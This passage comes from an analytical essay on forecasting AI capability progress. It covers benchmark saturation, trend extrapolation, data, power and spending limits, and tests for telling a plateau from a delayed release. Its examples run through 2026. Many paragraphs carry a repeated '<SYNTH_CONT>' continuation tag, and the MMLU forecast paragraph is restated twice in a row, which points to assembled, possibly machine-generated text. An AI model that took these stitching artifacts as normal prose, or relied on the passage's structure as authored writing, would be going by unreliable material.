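Saturation affects METR's time horizon too. The measure has no maximum, so the problem appears as a wider margin of error instead of a flat score. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That left very few tasks that could distinguish it from a model with twice its ability, which is why the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

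Even the middle of the scale had few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' time horizons were between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. One of the time-horizon study's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

Index scores also change after publication. Between Epoch AI's analyses of December 2025 and September 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3, which put GPT-5.2 ahead. Llama 3-70B, an older model from Meta, gained 3.4 points. The two analyses used somewhat different data, and Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks, including seven in the summer of 2026. Revisions like these hardly affect a two-year trend, but they can create or erase a one-point record.

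New methods can start a new curve just as the old one flattens. Astral Codex Ten describes how the aircraft speed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. A forecaster who studied only propellers could have found the right ceiling for propellers and still been wrong about the top speed of aircraft. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing until the last curve flattens. Whether AI plateaus therefore depends on whether anyone finds another method as powerful as reasoning, and past scores are almost no help in predicting that.

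People can also choose a trend after seeing where it leads. For the ECI, a trend from GPT-4 to GPT-4o rises 2.2 points a year, while one that ends at GPT-4.5, nine months later, rises 5.8. In the slopes Anthropic published for its own index, progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 with the break at Opus 4.5 and by a factor of 4.3 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. Hiding part of the data, as Epoch AI did, gives only partial protection, because the researchers already knew about reasoning models when they decided which curves to try.

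### A rising line can fail too

None of this makes it safe to forecast that the curve will keep rising. Extending Anthropic's steeper slope of 67 points a year from Mythos, which scored 161, gives about 201 by 9 November 2026. The best model scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, 27 points lower, and the difference between the two indices is probably far too small to explain that gap. In an older example, the aircraft speed record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no government or company had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine.

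Astral Codex Ten suggests a default for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. It is called Lindy's law, and it says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In one common version,

chance that the trend ends within the next s years = s / (a + s)

where a is the trend's age in years. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 made it seven years old in 2026, which gives a 22% chance of an end within two years.

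The main weakness of this calculation is that its result depends on the starting date. The faster trend on the ECI began with reasoning models in September 2024, so it was 20 months old when Astral Codex Ten published the calculation in May 2026. By the same formula, it had a 55% chance of ending within two years. Both figures can be right, because the faster trend could end and leave a slower one. Sandberg and colleagues also advise caution with this kind of reasoning, even for estimating an inflection point. The formula is a reasonable starting point for someone with no other information, and it rules out confident claims in either direction.

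### How capability forecasts turned out

Forecasts of how good models will be have mostly been too low, though their errors have usually been smaller than those of release-date forecasts. Before GPT-4 came out, a LessWrong author used an estimate of its loss to predict that it would score 79.4% on MMLU, up from GPT-3's 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

The author predicted that GPT-4 would score 79.4%. It scored 86.4%, and the author called this an error of about 8%. A commenter objected that near the top of a test it makes more sense to count mistakes. The author had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong and it got 13.6% wrong, so the forecast had about 50% too many mistakes. Both calculations are correct, but the second is more useful for a test close to saturation, because going from 98% to 99% halves the mistakes but hardly changes the score.

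Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found the same direction of error in the 69 resolved questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. Over all the questions, these errors cancelled out. About 70% of the final forecasts beat an even spread over the allowed range, but the average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. (On this scale, zero is an even spread and higher is better.)

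The best recent evidence is a survey in which AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
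| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores are from before OpenAI announced o3, which had already reached 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Some respondents knew about o3 and some probably didn't. Even so, two of the five forecasts were almost exact, and only the Cybench forecast was very far off. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores.

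The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was the only one that was clearly too high. Some respondents argued that scores were on the steep part of an S-curve and would soon approach the top of the test. They knew the ceiling, which people forecasting AI as a whole don't, but they still overshot because progress slowed before the best score got there. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its tasks, probably because they hadn't checked the maximum.

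Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X, so they were not typical of the public. But those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later, so their longer-term views made little difference to the accuracy of their one-year forecasts.

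The forecasters did worse on questions about consequences. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their median probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

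A forecast for 2026 became outdated much faster. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's January prediction of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The best model in January was at about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 the next month. The author, who now works at METR, raised the forecast to more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could make enough long tasks to check it.

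## Forecasting a limit from data, power and money

Past scores are a poor guide to where progress will stop, so some forecasters look at what goes into training instead. They estimate how much text, electricity or money is available and how fast developers' use of it is growing, then work out when the supply will run short.

Suppose the largest training run uses an amount D of some input today, the total supply is S, and use grows at a steady rate g. After t years, use has grown to D·e^(gt), which equals S when

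t = ln(S/D) / g

If use grows by a factor of G each year, g is ln G. If the supply also grows, at a rate h, the divisor becomes g − h, and the supply runs short only if g is larger than h.

The formula can be applied to training text. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). Epoch AI estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of public text are usable, and datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The formula gives ln(20)/ln(2.4), or 3.4 years, so datasets would reach the limit in autumn 2027. The table varies S and g in turn.

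| Usable text (tokens) | Yearly growth of datasets | Years from April 2024 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion | 2.4-fold | 3.4 | Autumn 2027 |
| 100 trillion | 2.4-fold | 2.2 | Mid-2026 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2.4-fold | 4.8 | Early 2029 |
| 300 trillion | 2.8-fold | 2.9 | Early 2027 |
| 300 trillion | 1.7-fold | 5.7 | End of 2029 |

The other two values of S are the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval. The faster growth rate is a doubling every eight months, a Stanford figure that appears in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). The slower rate is a 2022 estimate.

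Errors in the estimated supply of text matter less than one might expect. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the supply delays the limit by about nine and a half months, and even the tenfold difference between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens moves the date by only 2.6 years. An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally, so it moves the date most when the limit is far away.

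### Running out of text

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They estimated the stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and carefully filtered web pages, at about 9 trillion words. The largest datasets already contained 2 trillion. Their median date for using up the high-quality text was mid-2024, and they expected low-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

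In 2024 they revised the paper. The new median was 2028, with an 80% chance of a date between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, gives two main reasons for the change. Other researchers had found that well-filtered web pages could be better training material than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss of quality, which multiplied it by another two to five.

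The estimated supply rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. With use growing 2.4-fold a year, a thirtyfold increase in supply delays the limit by 3.9 years, which almost exactly matches the forecast's shift from 2024 to 2028. The 2022 paper had listed better filtering of low-quality text among the things that could prove it wrong, but had no estimate of how much difference it would make.

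Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a compute-optimal training run would use up the whole stock of text at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Compute-optimal training uses the mix of model size and data that gives the best model for a given amount of compute, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers instead "overtrain" a smaller model on more text, because it is cheaper to run once trained. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

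GPT-6 Astra was well short of both levels. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that Epoch AI estimated Astra's training compute at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its highest estimate for any model. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.3-fold a year, the typical rate for notable models since 2010, they will reach the lower level around the end of 2027 and the higher one in mid-2029.

These dates are uncertain. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's 90% bounds for compute estimates are a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, depending on the evidence. A tenfold error in the compute estimate for Astra would move both dates by about 19 months.

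The paper's formula also implies that Astra's dataset was roughly 56 trillion tokens if OpenAI trained it compute-optimally, or 125 trillion if it overtrained by the factor of five. Both figures are less than half of the estimated stock. The true number could be lower, because some of the compute went into reinforcement learning, which uses little of this text. OpenAI staff had blamed a shortage of good data for Orion's weak results in 2024, so a developer can run short of good data long before it uses up the total stock.

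A developer that had used all the text could still make its models larger. A common scaling law for this has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens T:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

E is the irreducible loss, and researchers fit A, B, α and β to the results of earlier models. With T fixed, a larger N still shrinks the second term, but the third doesn't change. In Epoch AI's version of this calculation, with 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model can reduce the loss by as much as a roughly 100-fold increase in compute-optimal training would, and then the loss levels off. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year, reaching that point would take at least three years. This is a real plateau only if nobody finds more data or a better way to learn from it.

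There are several places to look for more:

- Private messages and closed social networks could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Using them would violate people's privacy, and competing companies own them.
- Developers could pay people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.
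- Models can write text themselves. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year.

The last option is the most promising but the hardest to judge. When models train repeatedly on their own output, their writing can become repetitive and less like human writing. Training on model output works much better in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answer. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get past the shortage in some way like this.

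### Electric power and chips

In 2024 one forecaster gave a 33% chance that, straight after GPT-5, the number of chips in the largest training runs would grow much more slowly because data centres could not get enough electricity. GPT-4 had used perhaps 15,000 to 25,000 chips. At about a kilowatt each, including cooling and other equipment, they needed 15 to 25 megawatts (MW), while the largest data centre at the time used about 150 MW.

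A GPT-5 with ten times as many chips as its predecessor would need up to 250 MW. A GPT-6 with ten times as many again would need up to 2,500 MW, the output of two or three nuclear power plants. If such a site took four years to build, the number of chips could grow only 1.8-fold a year.

Commenters replied that a company could split one training run across several data centres, as Google had already done with Gemini. The forecaster accepted this and added a note that the claim was probably wrong.

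Astra fit neither the argument nor the reply. OpenAI pre-trained it on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate data centre in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai. Outside estimates put the power draw of a site with 400,000 such chips at about 900 MW, so Astra's chips would have drawn about 225 MW. The forecaster had expected that much power for GPT-5.

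Power therefore rose about tenfold from GPT-4 to Astra, while training compute rose nearly fortyfold. (This uses tmychow's estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, from *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*.) Better chips explain most of the difference, since by the same outside estimates the new ones do about 3.5 times as many calculations per watt. The forecaster had allowed for better hardware, but counting chips made its effect hard to see.

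Building data centers also took less time than the four years given in the argument. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said after Astra's launch that 400,000 chips were due to come online for what comes next. On the estimate above, those chips would draw about 900 MW.

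A shortage of hardware did hold back training for a while. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from autumn 2025, Epoch AI data analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. He said that using about half of the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible" because it also needed them for customers and experiments.

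You also pointed out that a model 100 times larger every two years requires ten times as much computing capacity every year, which he called unrealistic. A model 100 times larger every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing roughly fivefold a year.

You's forecast was that no pre-training run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Astra's estimate is 6% below that threshold and includes post-training, so nothing had contradicted the forecast as of December 2026. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or more, so it can't show whether the threshold was crossed. He was right, or very nearly right, that such a run was more than a year away, but outsiders may never know which.

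### Post-training and the size of GPT-6

The limit on reinforcement learning is the easiest of these to derive, because one stage of training can't keep growing much faster than the total compute that includes it. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, and released o3 four months after o1. The tenfold figure almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage. The total compute of the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year.

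Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025) estimated when the compute used for reasoning models' reinforcement learning would catch up with the compute used for the largest complete training runs. OpenAI had not published o1's training compute, so Epoch AI looked at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with similar scores. DeepSeek had used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's reinforcement learning, while the largest complete runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

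Growing tenfold every four months is a thousandfold a year, so g is 6.9. For the fourfold growth of the total, h is 1.4. The formula then gives

t = ln(10²⁶ / (6 × 10²³)) / (6.9 − 1.4) ≈ 0.9 years

Counting from R1's release in January 2025, that is the end of 2025, or spring 2026 with tenfold growth every five months. Epoch AI's guess was similar, perhaps within a year, and in September 2025 it wrote that growth at such rates probably could not last much more than another year. After that, reinforcement learning could still grow about fourfold a year, along with everything else.

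The rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute has ended. If it had continued tenfold every four months from R1's level, reinforcement learning alone would have taken about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2026, over 60 times the estimate for all of Astra's training. Even at tenfold every five months, it would have taken six times that estimate. Outsiders can't tell when the slowdown came, because OpenAI has not said how it divided Astra's compute. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

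Capability did not slow at the same time. Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored above the Epoch Capabilities Index's trend line in the autumn of 2026.

Data as well as compute could limit reinforcement learning. Models learn from difficult problems with checkable answers, and Epoch AI warned that developers might not find or write enough of them. It was also unsure how well the resulting skills would carry over to subjects outside mathematics and programming.

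Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take a larger training run than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from post-training were running out. It added that the prediction could be wrong if there were shortages of good text or training problems.

The forecast was right. tmychow estimates that GPT-4.5's pre-training used ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, or about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Astra is nearly four times that. The two estimates' margins of error could overlap, but OpenAI, which trained both models, called Astra its largest run.

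It is less clear whether the reasoning behind the forecast was right. OpenAI may have gone back to large runs because post-training had become expensive or because its new data centre was ready, and Epoch AI had mentioned both reasons.

Compute did not return to its old pace of growing a hundredfold per generation. Astra used about 38 times GPT-4's compute, so by that rule OpenAI would have named it something like GPT-4.8. A GPT-6 two full generations beyond GPT-4 would have needed about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 250 times as much as Astra. A forecaster who thought GPT-6's abilities required a run of that size would have concluded that those abilities were still years away, even with correct figures on chips and power.

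### Money

Money is harder to treat as a fixed supply because better models bring in more of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's has been growing threefold a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

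Revenue that grows as fast as spending never runs short, but the margin for a slowdown is thin. Anthropic's annual rate of revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. If its computing costs kept growing fourfold a year while revenue only doubled, costs would overtake revenue in

ln(65/40) / (ln 4 − ln 2) ≈ 0.7 years

If revenue tripled every year, it would take 1.7 years. Investors can cover a gap for a while, as they have for most of the industry's history, so this crossing point is more of a warning than a hard limit.

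The size of the world economy is a firmer limit. One per cent of world output is roughly $1.2 trillion a year. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year from $40 billion, it alone would reach that level in about two and a half years, or early 2029. Raising the limit to 2% would add only six months. Growth at this rate therefore almost certainly has to slow before 2030, even if everything goes well for the AI companies.

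### When an input runs short

Progress would continue if spending slowed, because developers get more out of the same money over time. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% range of about 1.3 to 6.3. Multiplying this factor by the yearly growth in compute gives the growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional compute.

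Effective compute now grows about 11-fold a year (4.3 × 2.5). If spending stopped growing and chips gave only 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, effective compute would still grow about 3.3-fold a year (1.3 × 2.5), half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, their recent rise of 14 points a year would slow to about 7, close to the pace before reasoning models.

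This is crude and probably too hopeful. Finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which also need chips, so a shortage of money would slow that work too. Progress would then slow a lot, but it would not plateau.

Developers can also shift computation from training to use by letting a model reason for longer when it answers. This still takes chips, but it doesn't need one enormous site or more training text. Epoch AI finds that the industry's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

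Forecasts of this kind tend to predict a limit too early, mainly because developers find substitutes for the scarce resource. A shortage makes substitutes more valuable, so developers put money and researchers into finding them. Until 2024 they spent far more on compute than on data, and Epoch AI expected that to change if text ran short. Forecasters can list possible substitutes, as Villalobos and colleagues did in 2022, but can rarely tell which will work or how well.

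Forecasters can at least measure physical inputs in advance. Epoch AI tracks data centre construction through satellite images and permits, so it can estimate a site's capacity before the site opens. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027.

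That is about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month. A compute-optimal run that used up all public text would occupy the whole site for about nine months, which is roughly the longest run that Epoch AI thinks worthwhile. It would therefore end in autumn 2028 at the earliest. Using several sites or lower-precision arithmetic could bring that date forward, and a developer that overtrained its model fivefold could use up the text in little more than a month.

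## Tests that separate a plateau from a delay

A months-long gap between models has three likely explanations. Developers may have tried to build a better model and failed, which would be a plateau. A company may be holding back a better model. Or one method may have stalled while another advances, as in late 2024, when Orion disappointed OpenAI just as reasoning models were becoming dominant.

Sometimes a next-generation model hasn't appeared because nobody has tried to train it yet. Altman's testimony to Congress implied that OpenAI would not start training GPT-5 before November 2023, so the lack of a GPT-5 that December was no evidence about whether larger models would still be better.

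| Question | Plateau | Held-back model | Change of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are rivals improving? | No, they stop near the same level | Yes | Yes, if they use the newer method |
| Is there evidence of a stronger unreleased model? | No | Often | Often, from the newer method |
| Is the reason for the delay specific and checkable? | Probably not | Often | The company may talk about the newer method instead |
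| Are unsaturated tests flat beyond their error? | Yes, for every company | For one company at most | Only for models that use the older method |
| Did a larger training run disappoint? | Yes, at several companies | No | Yes, if it relied on the older method |
| Is a given score getting cheaper? | Perhaps for a while | Yes | Yes |

An observer can first check rival labs' public scores, because a clear new record usually means that capabilities have not plateaued. If no rival has set one, the observer can look for signs of an unreleased model and a credible reason for the delay. The number of weeks without progress matters only after these checks.

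### Astra's proofs as an early signal

On 1 August 2026, six days before it announced the safety delay, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by what it called "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". One result showed that non-sofic groups exist, settling a central open question in group theory. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments itself, and people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts.

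Outsiders could check the proofs without having to trust OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes 249 pages of manuscripts and a certificate for each result in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no step left unproven. That August, the proofs were strong evidence that OpenAI had not run out of better models.

The proofs were less informative about how much better Astra was. OpenAI put the cost at roughly $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model. Willison (2026) read this as the cost per problem and pointed out that there was no report of how many other problems OpenAI had spent that much on without solving them. If it had tried 1,000 problems and published the ten it solved, Astra's success rate would have been 1%.

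An earlier contest, First Proof, avoided this difficulty because outsiders fixed the list of problems, so everyone knew how many an AI system had failed to solve. Eleven mathematicians chose ten unpublished problems from their own research and gave AI systems a week to solve them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model likely solved at least five, after the company had first claimed six.

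Such demonstrations are a poor guide to the release date. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős, found while testing an unreleased model. Its next numbered model, GPT-5.6, came out in July. Astra came out 33 days after its proofs.

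They also don't show that a model will be better at everything. On the day Astra was released, Willison quoted results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Astra scored 61 on a general index, the same as Sol. But Astra was about 8 points ahead of Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Someone who followed only the first index could have concluded that OpenAI had made no general progress since July.

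### Rivals can improve and still be approaching a ceiling

The summer of 2026 shows why rivals' scores need to be interpreted with some care. The table gives the best ECI score each of eight companies had reached by two dates, based on Epoch AI's data.

| Company | By 24 April 2026 | By 13 August 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 161.7 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 155.9 | 162.5 | 6.6 |
| Google | 154.6 | 157.1 | 2.5 |
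| Meta | 152.6 | 155.2 | 2.6 |
| xAI | 152.1 | 156.2 | 4.1 |
| Moonshot | 151.0 | 157.3 | 6.3 |
| Alibaba | 149.4 | 156.4 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek | 149.2 | 155.2 | 5.9 |

OpenAI was the only one of the eight that didn't improve, and it was the one with Astra in its laboratory. This looks like good evidence of a delay. (The April figure for Anthropic leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which isn't in the data.)

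But the other seven could have been catching up with a fixed ceiling. The gap between the best and worst of the eight shrank from 12.5 points to 7.3, while the record rose by only 0.8. A real plateau would produce the same pattern, with followers still improving after the leaders had stopped.

Over the next two months, models from three companies beat the summer's record of 162 by more than three points, which showed that 162 was not a ceiling. Astra scored 169. By 23 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had matched Astra, according to Epoch AI.

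A new record is much better evidence against a plateau than a gain by a trailing model, which may just be catching up. A small record is weak evidence, because it may be measurement error.

### Large training runs and falling prices

A larger training run that finishes and produces a disappointing model is the most direct evidence of a plateau, but it is easy to misread. By August 2025 there were two examples, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. According to Transformer, Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model but didn't seem markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

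Two disappointments at different companies are harder to dismiss than one. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, gave Transformer a different explanation, that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. Other companies were spending heavily on better algorithms, and a small training run with good methods can produce a better model than a large run with inferior ones.

It therefore matters whether the large run used the best methods of its time. If OpenAI had applied its latest post-training to a much larger model in 2025 and gained nothing, that would have been serious evidence of a plateau. The company apparently didn't have time to try. Astra, its largest run so far, used the newer methods and set a record.

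Falling prices are of limited use in telling a plateau from a delay. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology, which shows that developers and chip makers are still finding improvements. But prices would probably keep falling for some time after a plateau, because companies with equally good models would have little to compete on except price.

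A falling price can also be a sign of progress that doesn't show up in top scores. On Artificial Analysis's index of programming tasks, Astra matched Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. If top scores were flat and prices also stopped falling, that would be much more worrying than either alone.

### How long a flat period has to last

A flat record means something only if normal progress would have been large enough to measure in the same time. Suppose each model's score has an error of e points and the best score normally rises by r points a year. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has an error of √2·e, and normal progress exceeds this after

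T = √2·e / r years

In 2026 the leading models' ECI scores have 90% intervals of about 3 points either way, so the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 4.2 points. At the trend of 14 points a year, normal progress takes about 16 weeks to exceed that margin. A quarter without a gain is therefore within the noise, since the trend would add only 3.5 points, but a flat half-year would fall 7 points short of the trend, which is outside the margin of error.

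With these figures, measurement error would completely hide a normal quarter's gain about 9% of the time, but two quarters' gain only about 0.3% of the time.

| Pace (ECI points a year) | Error per model | Shortest meaningful flat period |
|---|---|---|
| 14, the trend since September 2024 | 3 | 16 weeks |
| 7, if progress slowed by half | 3 | 32 weeks |
| 6, the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 4.6, as for GPT-4 | 56 weeks |

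By this measure, GPT-4's year at the top was barely long enough to be evidence of a plateau, because its score was uncertain and progress at the time was slow.

The formula is only a rough guide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that each interval describes a model's position relative to the two models that fix the scale. New models probably share some of the error in that position, which would make the difference between them more precise than the formula implies. But the record holder got its score partly through luck in testing, so that score is more likely to be too high than too low, and real progress may take longer to show.

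A second check is to compare how long the current record has stood with how long records usually last. The median is about seven weeks, during which the trend rises by only 1.9 points. Of the 16 records set from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, 14 were beaten within 13 weeks, and the longest lasted 15. A three-month lead is therefore unusual but not alarming, while a six-month lead would be the longest since GPT-4's.

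Counting the weeks since the last record is a flawed test for a plateau, because even a tiny gain restarts the count. For example, Fable 5 set a record in June 2026 by beating GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points. A better test is how many points the record has gained over a longer period.

From 23 April to 13 August, the record rose by 0.8 points while the trend rose by 4.3. The 3.6-point shortfall was within the 4.2-point error. The shortfall passed 4.2 points on 30 August, four days before OpenAI launched Astra.

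Comparing the record with the trend line itself would have allowed a little more time, until 17 September, when the lower edge of Epoch AI's 90% band for new records reached Fable 5's score. Both methods are reasonable, but an observer who called a plateau on the earlier date would have been wrong within the week.

More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested, on simulated data, how quickly its method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. Detection took two to three months with realistic noise. But the method raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace hadn't changed, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Quadrupling or halving the size of the change mattered much less than the noise.

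Detecting a slowdown may be easier or harder. If the false-alarm rate were the same 38%, an alarm would multiply the odds of a slowdown by only 2.6 (1/0.38), even if the method never missed a real one. That would raise a 10% probability to 23%.

### Which tests can still show improvement

*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a test to an instrument that works only within a limited range. A test that is far too hard is as poor at distinguishing models as a saturated one.

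Two equally difficult tests can differ in how much a model must improve to go from a low score to a high one. In Epoch AI's methodology, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML both have an estimated difficulty of about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. If models gain 14 points a year, that takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

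Near the middle of each test's score range, a quarter of normal progress would raise the ARC-AGI score by about 17 percentage points and the WeirdML score by about 7. But by Epoch AI's formula, a model at 165 should already score about 98% on ARC-AGI, and the next 3.5 points would add less than one percentage point. A flat ARC-AGI score would then show only that the test had become too easy.

Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting them to a common range. Anyone without an index can apply the same limits to individual tests. If scores have stayed flat for two quarters on every test within those limits, across several subjects and companies, there may well be a plateau.

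### Whether the stated reason is checkable

A reason for delay is more credible if the company wrote down the rule behind it beforehand, says what has to change before release, and lets outsiders check the result. OpenAI's notice of 7 August 2026 met these criteria reasonably well. It cited a long-published threshold, listed new security measures and said that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model.

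OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the dangerous capability, which is a weaker claim than saying it had measured the capability. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) noted that the company didn't specify which of its two criteria the model might meet. OpenAI also gave no date, so no one could tell whether it had missed one.

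A company with nothing better to release could invent a safety problem, but outside testers would soon expose the lie. Altman risked much less when he said "there is no wall" in November 2024, because he didn't name a model, a measure or a date.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule, used earlier to update release dates, can also combine the results of these tests. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the whole field has reached a plateau, or odds of 1 to 9.

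A leading company then releases nothing for a quarter. If this is twice as likely under a plateau (say 40% compared with 20%), the odds of a plateau double. Next, a rival sets a clear new record. Without a plateau, the chance of this in a quarter might be 70%, a little below the past rate because the record has to come from a rival. With a plateau, it might be 10%, to allow for errors in testing. The record is therefore seven times as likely without a plateau.

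| Evidence | Odds of a plateau | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A long silence from one company | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| A rival's new record | 2 to 63 | 3% |

After the silence and the record, the observer is less worried about a plateau than at the start. If no rival had set a record, the odds of a plateau would have tripled to 6 to 9, or a 40% probability, because that outcome has a 90% chance under a plateau and a 30% chance otherwise.

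August 2026 was roughly such a case, with OpenAI holding Astra back and no new record since June. If results like Astra's proofs are five times more likely when there is no plateau, they would lower the probability of a plateau from 40% to about 12%, close to the observer's starting estimate.

The multiplication is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. In November 2024, The Information's report on Orion led within days to many articles about AI progress hitting a wall. A reader who updated on each article separately would have become almost certain of a plateau from a single report.

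### Four moments when people suspected a wall

The next table applies the tests to four moments, using events known at the time. The ECI did not exist at the first three, so some entries rely on scores from later data, though people could already see much of the same pattern in individual benchmarks.

| Test | Late 2023 | November 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Misled: none was clearly above GPT-4 | Helped: Anthropic had improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Helped: Google had taken the lead in March | Misled: no new record since June |
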